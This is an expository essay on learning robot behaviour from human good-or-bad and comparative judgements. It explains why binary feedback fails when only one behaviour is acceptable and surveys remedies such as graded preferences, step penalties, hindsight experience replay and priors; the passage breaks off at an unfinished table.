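# Learning from good-or-bad judgements when only one behaviour is acceptable, and what finer judgements add

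## How a machine learns from a human's judgements of its behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a machine on a person's judgements of its behaviour. The machine tries a behaviour, the person says whether it was better or worse than an earlier one, and the machine uses the answer to choose what to try next. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function, a formula that somebody has to write before training starts and that gives a number to every situation the machine can get into. Preference-based methods use the person's answers instead. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, describe the goal as finding the way of acting that is most consistent with the person's preferences.

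The learner is the system being trained, and the judge is the human, or a program standing in for one, who evaluates its behaviour. The robotics papers call the judge the "expert". How much the learner can learn from a judgement depends on how finely the judge can distinguish between behaviours. If the judge can only say "good" or "bad", and only one exact behaviour counts as good, nearly every attempt is judged "bad" and the learner cannot tell whether its last change helped. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) describes this case as a needle in a haystack.

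### Origin in swarm robotics

Swarm robotics is the attempt to get reliable work from many small, possibly unreliable robots acting together. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had already explained in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) why the usual training methods suit it poorly. They argued that simulators are of limited use because the computation needed grows faster than the number of robots, and because robots from the same production line differ enough to make the simulation inaccurate.

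A reward function is no easier to obtain. The goal is set for the whole swarm and does not determine what each robot should do, just as knowing what an ant colony must achieve does not determine how to design an ant. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's demonstration of the task, but a person can hardly act as a swarm robot and usually does not know how an individual robot should behave.

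The person can still watch two attempts and say which was better. In *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) require only that the person know whether there is progress.

Comparisons between behaviours are enough to learn from, at least in simulation. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) tested the idea on two standard problems, driving a car up a mountain and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 comparisons, its learner caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's demonstration. A program gave the answers in both tests, so they measured how few answers a learner needs when the answers are consistent, not how consistent a person would be.

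### A robot that has to dock

The 2013 paper describes training a real robot on a simplified docking task. In the full task, small robots must line up and dock with one another to form a larger machine. In the simplified version, a single e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, has to reach a second robot that stands still with its lights on.

A *state* is a situation that the learner can tell apart from others. Akrour and colleagues sort the camera image into 16 states: 15 combine one of five distances to the target with one of three directions, and the last means that nothing is in sight. In each state the robot can take one of five actions: stay put, go forward, go back, turn left or turn right. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action, here a list with one action for each state. There are 5¹⁶ such lists, about 153 billion, which is too many to try them all.

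A *trajectory* is the record of one run in which the robot follows a policy for 80 time steps. The robot's *behaviour* is what an onlooker sees it do during that run. The judge sees only the behaviour, which matters because a small change to a policy can change the behaviour a great deal or not at all.

*Utility* is the number the learner estimates for how much the judge values a behaviour. To compute it, the learner boils each trajectory down to 16 numbers, one for the time spent in each state, with early steps counting somewhat more than late ones. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

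U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₁₆u₁₆

The u's come from the learner's own log, but the w's, which represent what the judge cares about, are unknown. The learner collects the judge's answers to narrow them down.

An answer can take several forms. A *good-or-bad label* marks one run as good or bad, for example by whether it docked properly. A *comparison* records which of two runs is better, or that they *tie*. A *rating* puts one run on a scale, such as 4 out of 10.

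### One round of the loop

In each round, the robot carries out a policy for 80 steps. The judge compares the run with their memory of the best one so far and answers by triggering the robot's front sensors for "better", its back sensors for "worse", or its side sensors for "neither". The judge then puts the robot back at the start. Because the best run is remembered, the judge has to watch only one new run per answer instead of two.

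Next the learner updates its estimate of the weights. In an invented example with three states instead of 16 (nothing in sight, target far and target close), each run is described by the share of its time spent in each state. The best run so far has shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the new run has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Subtracting the best run's shares from the new run's gives −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3.

Now take two guesses about the judge. One puts all the weight on being close to the target, and makes the new run better by 0.3. The other puts all the weight on seeing nothing, and makes the new run worse by 0.4. If the judge answers "better", the guess about closeness gains credibility and its rival loses it. The learner should not rule the rival out completely, though, because judges slip. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, a companion workshop paper on the same robot, give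 the probability of the answer "better" as

P = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

where z is the new run's advantage according to the guess, and M is the size of advantage beyond which the judge no longer makes mistakes. With M at 0.5, their setting for the docking robot, P comes to 0.95 under the guess about closeness and 0.01 under its rival. The learner multiplies its confidence in each guess by these figures. Two guesses that began level are now almost ninety to one. The actual learner does the same with 50,000 guesses at a time.

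The 2013 system also learns from ties. It stores each tie as two statements, that the new run is at least as good as the old one and that the old run is at least as good as the new one. Together, these favour weights that rate the two runs equally.

Finally, the learner has to choose which run to show next, and the run it currently expects to be best is not always the right choice. Suppose two guesses about what the judge wants are equally credible, and the best run so far is worth 0.5 under both. A cautious candidate is worth 0.6 under both, while a bold one is worth 1.0 under one guess and 0 under the other. If the bold candidate fails, the learner can still use its old best run, so the bold candidate scores the average of 1.0 and 0.5, which is 0.75, and beats the cautious one. The selection rule in these papers, the "expected utility of selection", is based on this idea, though the example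 leaves out the judge's mistakes. The rule favours untried behaviour for as long as the learner is unsure what the judge wants.

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues compared learning with and without the utility estimate in a simulated maze, again with a program as judge. With the estimate, the robot reached the far end after 39 demonstrations on average. Without it, the learner varied its best policy and asked the judge about every variation, which took 140 demonstrations on average. The estimate let the learner discard unpromising policies before showing them to the judge.

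### The two lessons of 2013

Akrour and colleagues end the 2013 paper with lessons from training the e-puck and a simulated robot on a grid. They served as the judges themselves, and they report that judges make mistakes. They add that a judge needs to make fine distinctions, and they name two places on the scale where this matters.

The judge must be able to tell bad behaviour from very bad. Otherwise the learner faces the needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which "everything is bad, except the exact target behavior". For example, a robot might fail to dock in one run because it turns away and loses sight of the target, and in another because it stops a little to the left of it. If the judge rates the second run as less bad, the learner has a direction to search in.

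The judge must also be able to tell good behaviour from very good, which the paper illustrates as the difference "between visiting the target state and staying in it". A robot that touches the target position and drives on has visited it, but the docking task needs the robot to stop there. The distinction is meant to limit over-exploration, in which the learner keeps trying new behaviours after it has found an acceptable one and never settles.

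Distinguishing between degrees of failure and distinguishing between degrees of success are separate requirements, and a judge can meet one without the other. A judge who measures every near miss to the centimetre but counts any contact, however brief, as full success will teach the robot to reach the target but not to stay there. A judge who grades successful dockings carefully but treats all failures alike can't guide the robot until it docks by luck, because before then there are no successes to grade.

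The paper presents the need to separate bad from very bad as already known and does not test it. It only suggests a need to separate good from very good, based on a tentative reading of one simulated experiment in which the learner kept roaming the grid.

A judgement that separates behaviours within the bad ones, or within the good ones, is a *graded preference*.

### The format of an answer and its resolution

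The *format* of an answer (label, comparison or rating) is separate from its *resolution*, meaning which behaviours the judge can tell apart, so the points above are not in themselves a reason to replace labels with comparisons. Suppose a judge has watched the two failed docking runs above, the one that lost sight of the target and the near miss.

| Format | Judge who can tell the two failures apart | Judge who cannot |
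|---|---|---|
| Good-or-bad label | bad, bad | bad, bad |
| Comparison | the near miss is better | tie |
| Rating out of 10 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 |

The sharp-eyed judge can tell the learner which failures are better through comparisons, but not through good-or-bad labels. The other judge sees no difference between failures and will answer "tie" for every pair of them until the robot docks, so the learner has as many behaviours to search through as it did with labels. Ratings do not help with this judge either, because a ten-point scale on which the judge uses only 1 and 10 gives the same information as a good-or-bad label.

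In the maze experiment of 2011, the resolution of the judgements was an explicit setting. A program stood in for the judge and compared two runs at a time. It ranked higher the run that reached the end sooner or, failing that, came closer to it, and differences under 50 time steps or 50 units of distance counted as a tie. These thresholds set the resolution, and they can change while the format remains a comparison. For example, runs lasted 2,000 steps, so raising the time threshold to 2,000 would make any two successful runs tie.

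The term "binary feedback" can refer to two kinds of judgement. Akrour and colleagues use it for the better-or-worse answers of their earlier system, but a good-or-bad label is also binary. A comparison can rank one failed run above another, while a good-or-bad label marks both as bad because it judges each run against a fixed standard.

Wirth and colleagues point out that ratings imply comparisons, since a run rated 4 beats a run rated 1, but comparisons do not yield ratings. Good-or-bad labels also imply some comparisons if every good run is treated as better than every bad one, though the labels can't be recovered from comparisons. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If exactly one run is good, the labels order nine of those pairs, and if none is good, they order none. A rating can carry more information than a comparison, but Wirth and colleagues add that it is not clear whether people can supply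 the extra information reliably.

The answer format can also make poor resolution worse. The workshop version of the docking experiment offered only "better" and "worse", so a judge who saw two equally bad runs had to guess, and the learner recorded the guess as a preference. The "neither" answer in the other 2013 paper removes the need to guess.

Hopeless runs are common at the start. Sebag and colleagues say that teachers go wrong when the demonstrations are close to each other or equally bad. Akrour and colleagues likewise call the opening rounds the most delicate, because the runs then have low utility and are harder to compare. So the judge finds it hardest to tell bad from very bad at the stage when the learner most needs it. To make this easier, the 2011 system picked two first runs that were as eventful and as different from each other as possible. In the maze, after the very first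 steps, it did no better than a version that started from random runs.

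## Why a good-or-bad label says almost nothing when one behaviour is right

Suppose the judge gives up on telling failures apart and answers only "good" or "bad". The argument that the learner then gets almost no guidance has four premises:

1. Exactly one of N possible behaviours is acceptable.
2. The judge's answer reveals only whether the behaviour just shown is the acceptable one.
3. Before the first trial, the learner has no reason to expect one behaviour to be right more than another.
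4. When the judge rejects a behaviour, the learner can strike it off the list but learns nothing else about the others.

The learner can therefore do no better than try the behaviours one by one.

Someone guessing the four-digit code of a bicycle lock is in this position. The lock stays shut whether the guess has one wrong digit or four. After m failed codes, 10,000 − m remain, all equally likely, so no order of trying them is better than any other. Sebag and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a robot searching for treasure, which receives no reward until it reaches the treasure.

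The last premise follows from the other three, because if all N candidates start out equally likely and the judge rules out one, the rest stay equally likely. It is stated separately because a learner usually gets more information from a trial than the judge's answer. The docking robot, for example, also has its own log of where it went.

### The cost in trials and in bits

In whatever order the learner goes through the list, the acceptable behaviour is equally likely to be in any place from 1 to N. The expected number of trials is the average of those places:

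(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

For the bicycle lock, this is about 5,000 trials. For a behaviour made up of 20 left-or-right choices, N is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the learner needs about 524,000 trials on average. A learner that keeps no record and picks at random each time needs N trials on average, so a perfect memory only halves the average number of trials.

Information theory shows where the time goes. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a question whose two possible answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the list of candidates, and 20 halvings reduce 1,048,576 candidates to one, so the learner needs 20 bits. When one answer is likelier than the other, the answer carries less than a bit on average. If "good" has probability p, the average is the *entropy*:

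H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

When p is 1 in 1,048,576, the first label carries about 0.00002 bits on average. Most of that, 0.0000191 bits, comes from the remote chance of a "good", which would supply all 20 bits. The learner will almost certainly get a "bad", which supplies only 0.0000014 bits.

If the judge says "bad" 524,288 times in a row, the learner has only halved its list of candidates and still needs 19 of the 20 bits. Labels become more informative as the list shrinks, and with two candidates left a label carries a full bit. This is why dividing 20 bits by the information in the first label gives almost a million trials, nearly twice the correct number.

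All of this assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge always recognises the target but also calls 1% of the other behaviours good. The learner will then hear its first "good" after about 100 trials, and the chance that this behaviour is the target is about 1 in 10,500. If the judge mistakenly calls the target bad, a learner that never repeats a behaviour will never try the target again.

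### Proofs that no cleverer search exists

It might seem that a smart enough learner could find a shortcut. Computer scientists have proved in several settings that it can't.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. In a *membership query*, the learner names an item and is told whether it belongs to the set, just as a good-or-bad label tells a learner whether a behaviour is acceptable. If the set contains a single string of n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ candidates. An opponent who has not settled on a target can answer "no" as long as at least two candidates remain, because each "no" rules out at most one candidate and is consistent with all the others. Any method that is sure to identify the target must therefore ask 2ⁿ − 1 questions in the worst case, after which only one candidate is left.

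Angluin describes the answer to a membership query as one bit of information. That is the most a yes or no can carry, and when only one behaviour is right, the first answer carries a tiny fraction of a bit.

The bound also covers several other kinds of question, with one exception. If the learner may ask whether the target set lies inside a set it proposes, and a "no" must come with a target item missing from that set, one question is enough to identify the target. For a robot, this would require a judge who says "no, I wanted this" and shows the right behaviour. The judge can't show it in the swarm robotics case that Akrour and colleagues started from.

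Learning to predict the judge's labels is much easier than finding the target. Angluin shows that if the learner only has to classify randomly drawn strings correctly most of the time, the number of labelled examples it needs grows in proportion to the string length n instead of 2ⁿ. With 20 binary digits and all strings equally likely, a learner that predicts "bad" for everything is wrong on about one string in a million, but its predictions don't help it find the behaviour the judge wants.

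Angluin's bound concerns the worst case. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, proved the matching result for the average number of trials. In *black-box optimisation*, an algorithm looks for the point with the highest value and can learn values only by trying points. The *needle function* is 1 at one unknown point and 0 everywhere else. On this function, the best possible algorithm needs (N + 1)/2 trials on average, the same figure as above.

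The model gives the algorithm unlimited memory and computing time, correct answers, and advance information that it faces a needle function. The count also stops as soon as the algorithm tries the right point. A real learner with a human judge isn't guaranteed any of these advantages, so we shouldn't expect it to do better under the four premises.

The proof relies on placing the needle at random, which means assuming that all behaviours are equally likely to be the right one at the start. A weaker result holds without that assumption. If a strategy averages (N + 1)/2 trials over all positions of the needle, at least one position must take that many trials or more. A learner with a hunch can do better when the hunch is right, but it isn't guaranteed to do better wherever the needle is.

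Droste and colleagues also show that the best algorithm needs at most (N + 1)/2 trials on average for any problem on N points, since it can always try the points in random order. The needle function requires that many, so no problem in this kind of search is harder.

### When choosing the questions does not help

In both results, the learner can choose what to ask, which in other problems greatly reduces the number of labels it needs. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) sets out when choosing helps in this way and when it doesn't. In *active learning*, the learner has plenty of unlabelled examples, and only the labels it requests are counted.

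Suppose the examples are points on a line, and every point above some unknown threshold is good. A learner that takes labels as they come needs on the order of 1,000 to get the error below one in a thousand. An active learner chooses which points to have labelled, so it can start in the middle. If that point is good, the threshold is lower, and if it is bad, the threshold is higher. Each label chosen this way halves the range where the threshold could be, so about ten are enough.

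If the line is divided into 1,000 equal segments and the good points fill exactly one of them, a "bad" label rules out only the segment it falls in. The learner may therefore need about 1,000 labels, even if it chooses which points to have labelled. Dasgupta concludes that active learning, which lets the learner make that choice, "doesn't help at all" in choosing among these possibilities.

*The true sample complexity of active learning*, a later paper, objects to reading too much into such bounds. It argues that active learning often does help in the limit in cases of this kind, sometimes reducing the number of labels needed exponentially. The limit here means demanding ever greater accuracy about a fixed target. If the good segment has a fixed length, the learner has to find it only once and can then locate its ends to any accuracy with few further labels. This doesn't help a learner with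 one acceptable behaviour among N, because it needs all its labels to find that behaviour.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "needle in the haystack" came to robotics from older work on evolution and search. In 2003, Droste and colleagues described it as the established name for their problem in evolutionary computation, the field that designs search methods modelled on natural selection. Akrour and colleagues used it ten years later without giving a source.

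*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) gives an early example. It describes a hypothetical organism whose small neural network has 20 possible connections, each present or absent. The network improves the organism's chances of reproducing only if all 20 are right, so evolution can only try networks at random from the 2²⁰ possibilities. Hinton and Nowlan compare the good network to a needle in a haystack, and say that random search is a reasonable strategy when one combination is good and all the others are equally bad.

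Hinton and Nowlan studied how organisms could escape the problem. In their simulation, a gene could fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it open, in which case the organism tried random settings during its lifetime. An organism with ten connections correctly fixed and ten left open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the good network on each try, while one with fifteen correctly fixed has a 1 in 32 chance. Being nearly right therefore improved an organism's prospects, although a partly correct network still brought no benefit. The simulated population found the good network with far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, and without lifetime learning it never did. They liken this to searching a haystack "when someone tells you when you are getting close". Akrour and colleagues later asked the human judge for much the same help.

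### Rare successes and two-valued answers

A good-or-bad label carries little information here mainly because only one behaviour is acceptable, and less because the judge has only two labels to choose from. This becomes clear when more than one behaviour is allowed.

If a fraction q of all behaviours is acceptable, a learner that picks at random needs 1/q trials on average to find an acceptable one, however many behaviours there are. With a billion behaviours of which a tenth are acceptable, the learner needs about ten trials, even though the judge still says only "good" or "bad".

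| Share of behaviours that are acceptable | Information in the first label | Random trials until the first "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 bits | 1,048,576 |

The middle column would look the same if "good" and "bad" were swapped. If 99 behaviours in 100 are acceptable, the first label also carries only 0.08 bits, but the learner hardly needs it, because its first attempt will probably be acceptable. Low information per label is a problem only when "good" is the rare label.

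The same is true of Dasgupta's line. If the good points cover a tenth of the line instead of a thousandth, the learner needs about ten random labels to hit one of them. It can then find each end of the good stretch by repeated halving, which takes about ten labels per end. The learner now needs about 30 labels in total instead of about 1,000, even though the labels are as coarse as before.

The docking robot has 153 billion policies, but many produce the same behaviour because the robot never uses the actions that a policy assigns to states it doesn't visit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot's movements are perfectly repeatable and that the one acceptable run passes through only six of the 16 states. The actions for the other ten states then make no difference, so 5¹⁰ policies, nearly ten million, all produce that run. This makes one policy in 15,625 right. Finding one by trial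 and error would still take far more trials than a person could sit through, but far fewer than the 76 billion expected if only a single policy worked.

A theorem by Droste and colleagues separates the effect of having few possible answers from the effect of one answer being rare. If each trial has at most k possible answers, and any of the N points could be the unique best one, the search takes on average at least log_k N − 1 trials, with the logarithm rounded up. For 2²⁰ points, that is 19 trials with two possible answers and 6 with ten. Having only two answers therefore accounts for 19 trials, and the other half a million are needed because one of the two answers almost never occurs.

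Feedback with only two possible answers can be enough to find a unique target quickly. In one of their examples, an algorithm has to discover the correct order of n items. It proposes an order and uses the reply only to learn whether every item is in the wrong place. More than a third of random guesses put every item in the wrong place, and each such guess rules out one position for every item. The number of guesses needed grows in proportion to n log n. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and by a rough count the strategy needs about 120 guesses. With a judge who says only whether the whole order is correct, the expected number is 1.8 million.

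A finer scale does not help if the grades are unrelated to the target. Droste and colleagues illustrate this with the *trap function*, which scores a string of n binary digits by the number of ones in it, except that one hidden string scores 2n. With 20 digits, the hidden string scores 40 and the others score between 0 and 20. The learner could have worked out every ordinary score by counting ones, so it learns no more than it would from a needle function, and the best possible search takes just as long on both. Most search methods do considerably worse, because they follow the rising scores to the string of all ones, and the hidden string is usually somewhere else.

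How much an answer helps therefore depends on how evenly it divides the remaining candidates for what the judge wants. Dasgupta's *splitting index* measures this, and Akrour and colleagues used it in 2012 to explain how their learner picks the next run to show. Ideally, half of the remaining candidates would rank the new run above the best one so far, and the other half would rank it below. The index is the share of candidates in the smaller group, so its highest value is one half. Under the four premises, the smaller group never contains more than one candidate, and the index starts at 1/N.

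The other premises may not hold either. A learner rarely starts with equal expectations of every behaviour, since experience with similar tasks or a sensible first policy can favour some of them. A rejected run can also reveal something about other runs if they share parts with it, or if the learner treats the failure as a success at something else. How the judge reports results can also matter. Droste and colleagues show that finding the shortest routes from one place to all others can be a needle problem when the judge gives each plan a single total score, but takes a number of trials only proportional to the number of places when the judge scores each route separately.

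## When a failed attempt still teaches something

Even when the judge says only "good" or "bad" and accepts only one behaviour, the learner may be able to avoid the long search. The other two premises are that the learner has no expectations before the first trial, and that it learns nothing about the remaining behaviours from a rejected one. In practice, robots often have some expectations and can often learn from a rejection.

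### Many policies, few behaviours

RiverSwim is a test problem with N states in a row. The robot starts at the left end, chooses in each state whether to go left or right, and has to reach the right end. A policy lists one choice for each state, so there are 2ᴺ policies.

Akrour and colleagues, who analysed the problem in 2011, point out that the behaviour depends only on the first state in which the policy's action is "left". The robot moves right until it reaches that state and then turns back, so it never uses the choices for the states beyond it. If the learner describes a run by the states the robot visited, there are only N different behaviours. With 20 states, 1,048,576 policies produce 20 behaviours.

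A single "bad" now rules out many policies. If the robot turns back in the first state and the judge rejects the run, the learner can discard every policy that begins with "left", which is half of them. If the robot turns back in the second state, another "bad" removes half of the remainder. A learner that shows the 20 behaviours in random order needs 10.5 answers on average, compared with about 350,000 if it treats the policies as unrelated. The judge's answers are just as coarse in both cases. (The paper's convergence proof for RiverSwim does need a finer judge, who prefers runs that get farther.)

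To make this saving, the learner needs a description in which runs that look the same to the judge also look the same to the learner. It also needs a way to produce new behaviours. In RiverSwim, it can take the policy that got farthest and change the choice in the state where the robot turned back. Drawing policies at random would be impractical, since only one in 524,288 reaches the right end.

The same paper includes a 4-by-4 grid where the robot starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one and stay there. It can move in four directions, and a run lasts 16 steps. There are 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) policies, but only 6,334 distinguishable behaviours.

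One learner in this test, *novelty search*, ignored the judge's preferences and always chose the run least like anything it had shown before. It found an optimal policy at about the 20th run, while the preference learner, which used the judge's comparisons, needed about 30. Twenty shortest routes connect the two corners. If the optimal behaviours are those that take one of these routes and then stay, a learner picking behaviours at random would need about 300 runs, so looking for novelty was much better than chance.

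A good-or-bad label is enough for novelty search, because the judge only has to recognise success. But novelty search doesn't build on its successes. In the first 100 runs, it found two optimal policies on average, while the preference learner found about 25.

### The maze experiment

A 4-by-4 grid is small enough for a computer to list every behaviour. The 2011 maze experiment was a harder test of whether a good description helps.

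A simulated robot had to cross a maze to a green zone on the far side. Its eight infrared sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places away from the walls looked alike. A robot taking the right route would have needed about 1,000 of the 2,000 steps in a run. The policy was a small neural network whose 121 weights determined how it turned sensor readings into motor commands.

The learner built its own description of each run. At every step, it compared the current sensor and motor readings with a list of states it had already met, and added a new state if none was close enough. It recorded the share of time the robot spent in each state and estimated the run's utility as a weighted sum of these shares. Before each demonstration, it tried 70 candidate policies without the judge and picked the one with the best combination of estimated utility and novelty.

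Akrour and colleagues repeated the experiment 41 times and compared several learners:

| Learner | Average result |
|---|---|
| Estimates utility from behaviour | Reaches the far end after 39 demonstrations |
| Uses the judge's answers without estimating utility | Reaches the far end after 140 demonstrations |
| Estimates utility from the network's weights | No faster than using the judge's answers alone |
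| Novelty search | Worse than using the judge's answers alone |

The first and third learners had the same kind of judge and policy, and differed only in how they described what the judge had seen. Two networks with similar weights can behave very differently, so a judgement of one is weak evidence about the other. Two runs that spend similar shares of their time in each state are more likely to deserve similar judgements.

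Saving the judge's time required roughly 2,700 trial runs that nobody watched, 70 for each of the 39 demonstrations. This is acceptable for a robot that can practise alone, but less so for one that somebody has to carry back to the start each time.

The judge in this experiment could also grade failures, since the program preferred runs that came closer to the target. The result therefore shows that a good description helps a learner make better use of graded answers, but not that it would let a learner succeed with only good-or-bad labels. Novelty search, the method most like such a learner, did poorly. Akrour and colleagues suggest that it may not work well in larger policy spaces.

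A second experiment gave similar results. Two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying near each other, which was difficult because most policies let them wander apart. Estimating utility made learning about ten times faster than using the judge's answers alone, and novelty search was again slightly slower.

### What a tie teaches

A judge who sees all failures as equally bad will answer "tie" whenever the learner shows two of them. If utility is a weighted sum of the time spent in each state, each tie still gives the learner an equation for the weights, because the two failures must have equal utility.

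Take again the robot with three states: nothing in sight, target far and target close. In one failed run, it divides its time 0.5, 0.5 and 0 between them. In another, the shares are 0.1, 0.9 and 0. If the judge calls this a tie, then

0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.1w₁ + 0.9w₂

and so w₁ = w₂. The judge cares equally about the two states that the robot has tried. The third weight doesn't appear in the equation because the robot never got close to the target. If the judge wants anything at all, it must have to do with the third state, and the learner should go there next.

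The docking robot has 16 states and five actions. Suppose that each new run adds one state the robot hasn't tried, and the judge calls every failure a tie. After each tie, the learner can give the new state the same weight as the others. It has at most 16 states to check, instead of 5¹⁶ policies. Two "bad" labels would be as useful as a tie if the learner knew that all bad runs were equally bad.

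This is an illustration, not a result from the 2013 paper by Akrour and colleagues. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and cares about the same states that the learner can tell apart, and that the learner can steer the robot into any state it chooses. The docking robot's designers gave it some help with steering by providing a model of how its actions would change its state.

The most important assumption is that utility is a weighted sum, so that a run earns some credit for any time in the target state, however short. A judge with only one acceptable behaviour may not give that credit. If the robot has to drive to the target and stay, but it touches the target and drives on, the judge says "bad", as it does for other failed runs. The learner then concludes that the target state is worth no more than the others. Once it has tried all 16 states, it has no new ones to try, even though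 it has already visited the target.

### A cost for every step

A learner that can recognise states can also search better without estimating what the judge wants. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a small change to the reward can turn a hopeless search into a manageable one, even if the reward indicates only whether the robot has reached its goal.

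They studied *Q-learning*, in which the learner keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. It takes the action with the highest estimate, then replaces that estimate with the reward it received plus the highest estimate for the new state.

Suppose the learner gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and the table starts at zero. Until the learner reaches the goal, each update replaces a zero with another zero, so every action keeps the same value. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows that this learner does no better than a random walk, and the number of steps a random walk takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

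Now suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the run ends at the goal. Each time the learner tries an action, it lowers its estimate of that action's value, so untried actions look better. This gradually pushes the learner out of the area it knows. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of states. The reward still indicates only that the learner hasn't reached the goal yet.

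An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A robot starts in the first of 20 states in a row, and the goal is the last. In every state it can step forward or jump back to the start, except in the first, where it can only step forward. A random walk takes 786,430 steps on average to reach the goal. Q-learning with a penalty of 1 per step never takes more than 550. Its table holds a number for each action in each state, and when the robot reaches the goal, these numbers add up to minus the number of steps taken. No number can fall below minus the fewest steps needed to reach the goal starting with that action, and these limits add up to −550.

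Koenig found that the reward of 1 at the goal works just as well as the penalty if the table starts at 1 instead of zero and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In both versions, the learner initially overestimates every action and has to try it to correct the estimate.

A better method can reduce the number of steps only so far. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe an arrangement of n states in which any learner that doesn't know the effects of its actions may need (n³ − n)/6 steps to reach the goal, or 1,330 steps for 20 states. In some other arrangements, remembering a map makes the worst case grow with n² instead of n³.

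More recent work supports training robots with a constant penalty for each step. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared this penalty with rewards that guide the robot towards the target, on both simulated and industrial robot arms. The learners trained with the penalty did better, even when scored by the guiding reward.

This method relies on conditions that the basic problem doesn't guarantee. The robot must recognise which state it is in, and its actions must have repeatable effects. It must be able to get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from any mistake. It also needs a signal as soon as it reaches the goal, whereas a judge who labels runs good or bad might do so only after the run ends. And there must be few enough states to search in practice.

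### Treating a miss as a hit

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, studied a problem with far too many states to visit. Their learner starts with a string of n binary digits and must turn it into a target string. Each action flips one digit, each step carries a penalty of 1 until the strings match, and the learner gets n steps per attempt.

With 13 digits there are 8,192 strings, and an attempt passes through at most 13 new ones, so a learner that flips digits at random will hit the target at best about once in 630 attempts. With 50 digits, it will do so at best once in more than 22 trillion attempts. The penalty for each step doesn't help a learner that never experiences success. Andrychowicz and colleagues add that methods for exploring more widely don't help either, because there are too many strings.

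In the experiment, Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table solved the task for up to 13 digits. With *hindsight experience replay*, it solved the task for up to 50 digits.

After an attempt, the learner stores what happened twice, once with the original target and once as if the string it ended on had been the target. Suppose it starts from 0000 with the target 1011, and its four flips take it through 0100, 0101 and 0100 to 0110. The attempt failed to reach 1011, but the last flip would have been a success if the target had been 0110, so the learner has found out how to get from 0100 to 0110. From many such examples, the network can learn to flip the digits that differ from the target, whatever the target is.

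Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested hindsight on a simulated robot arm with three separate tasks, which were to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box into the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. Without hindsight, the learner solved none of the tasks. Extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding, but not on the others. With hindsight, the learner solved all three almost perfectly. The policy for lifting a box succeeded in two out of five trials on a real arm, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise added to the observations.

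They also tried replacing the two-valued reward with several simple rewards for moving the object closer to the target. The learner then failed at all three tasks, with or without hindsight. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, probably because clumsy pushes lowered its reward. More detailed feedback can therefore be worse than a two-valued reward if it discourages the learner from trying.

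Later experiments helped clarify when the method works. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), a different kind of learner managed 8 digits without hindsight, but hindsight proved important at 16. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced another hindsight method that also copes with 50 digits. It also tested hindsight experience replay on a similar task, steering a point through continuous space, where performance fell drastically as the number of dimensions grew. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found that the learner struggles to learn from rare rewards if too small a share of attempts is relabelled, and becomes unstable if the share is too large.

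Hindsight needs the target itself. The network receives the target string as an input and can check whether any string matches any target, but in the bare problem only the judge knows the target. A learner could still use hindsight to practise reaching every state at will, which would provide the steering that the 16-state illustration assumed. It would then show the judge one state after another. With 2⁵⁰ possible strings, it could produce any of them but would not know which one the judge wanted.

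If the learner knows the target, it can also choose what to practise. *DISCOVER* (2025) proposes practising on goals that lie in the direction of the target, which requires some indication of what the target is. Its bound on the time until the target comes within reach depends on the target's initial distance, but not on the size of the space of possible tasks.

### Starting with a good guess

The methods so far mostly get more out of each attempt. A learner can also start with a reason to expect some behaviours to be right, known as a *prior*, which often comes from a demonstration by a person.

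Suppose a person demonstrates the earlier behaviour of 20 left-or-right choices and gets 18 of them right, but nobody knows which 18. The learner can try the demonstration first, then every behaviour that differs from it in one choice, then every behaviour that differs in two. It will find the target within 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 trials. Without the demonstration, it would need about 524,000 on average. The judge gives only good-or-bad labels in both cases.

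A prior can also take the form of probabilities. If the learner makes each of the 20 choices correctly with probability 0.9, it gets all of them right about once in eight attempts. But the prior may be wrong. In the next table, the learner draws every behaviour from the same prior, which gives the correct option a probability of only 0.1 for some of the choices.

| Choices on which the prior is wrong | Average number of attempts |
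|---|---|
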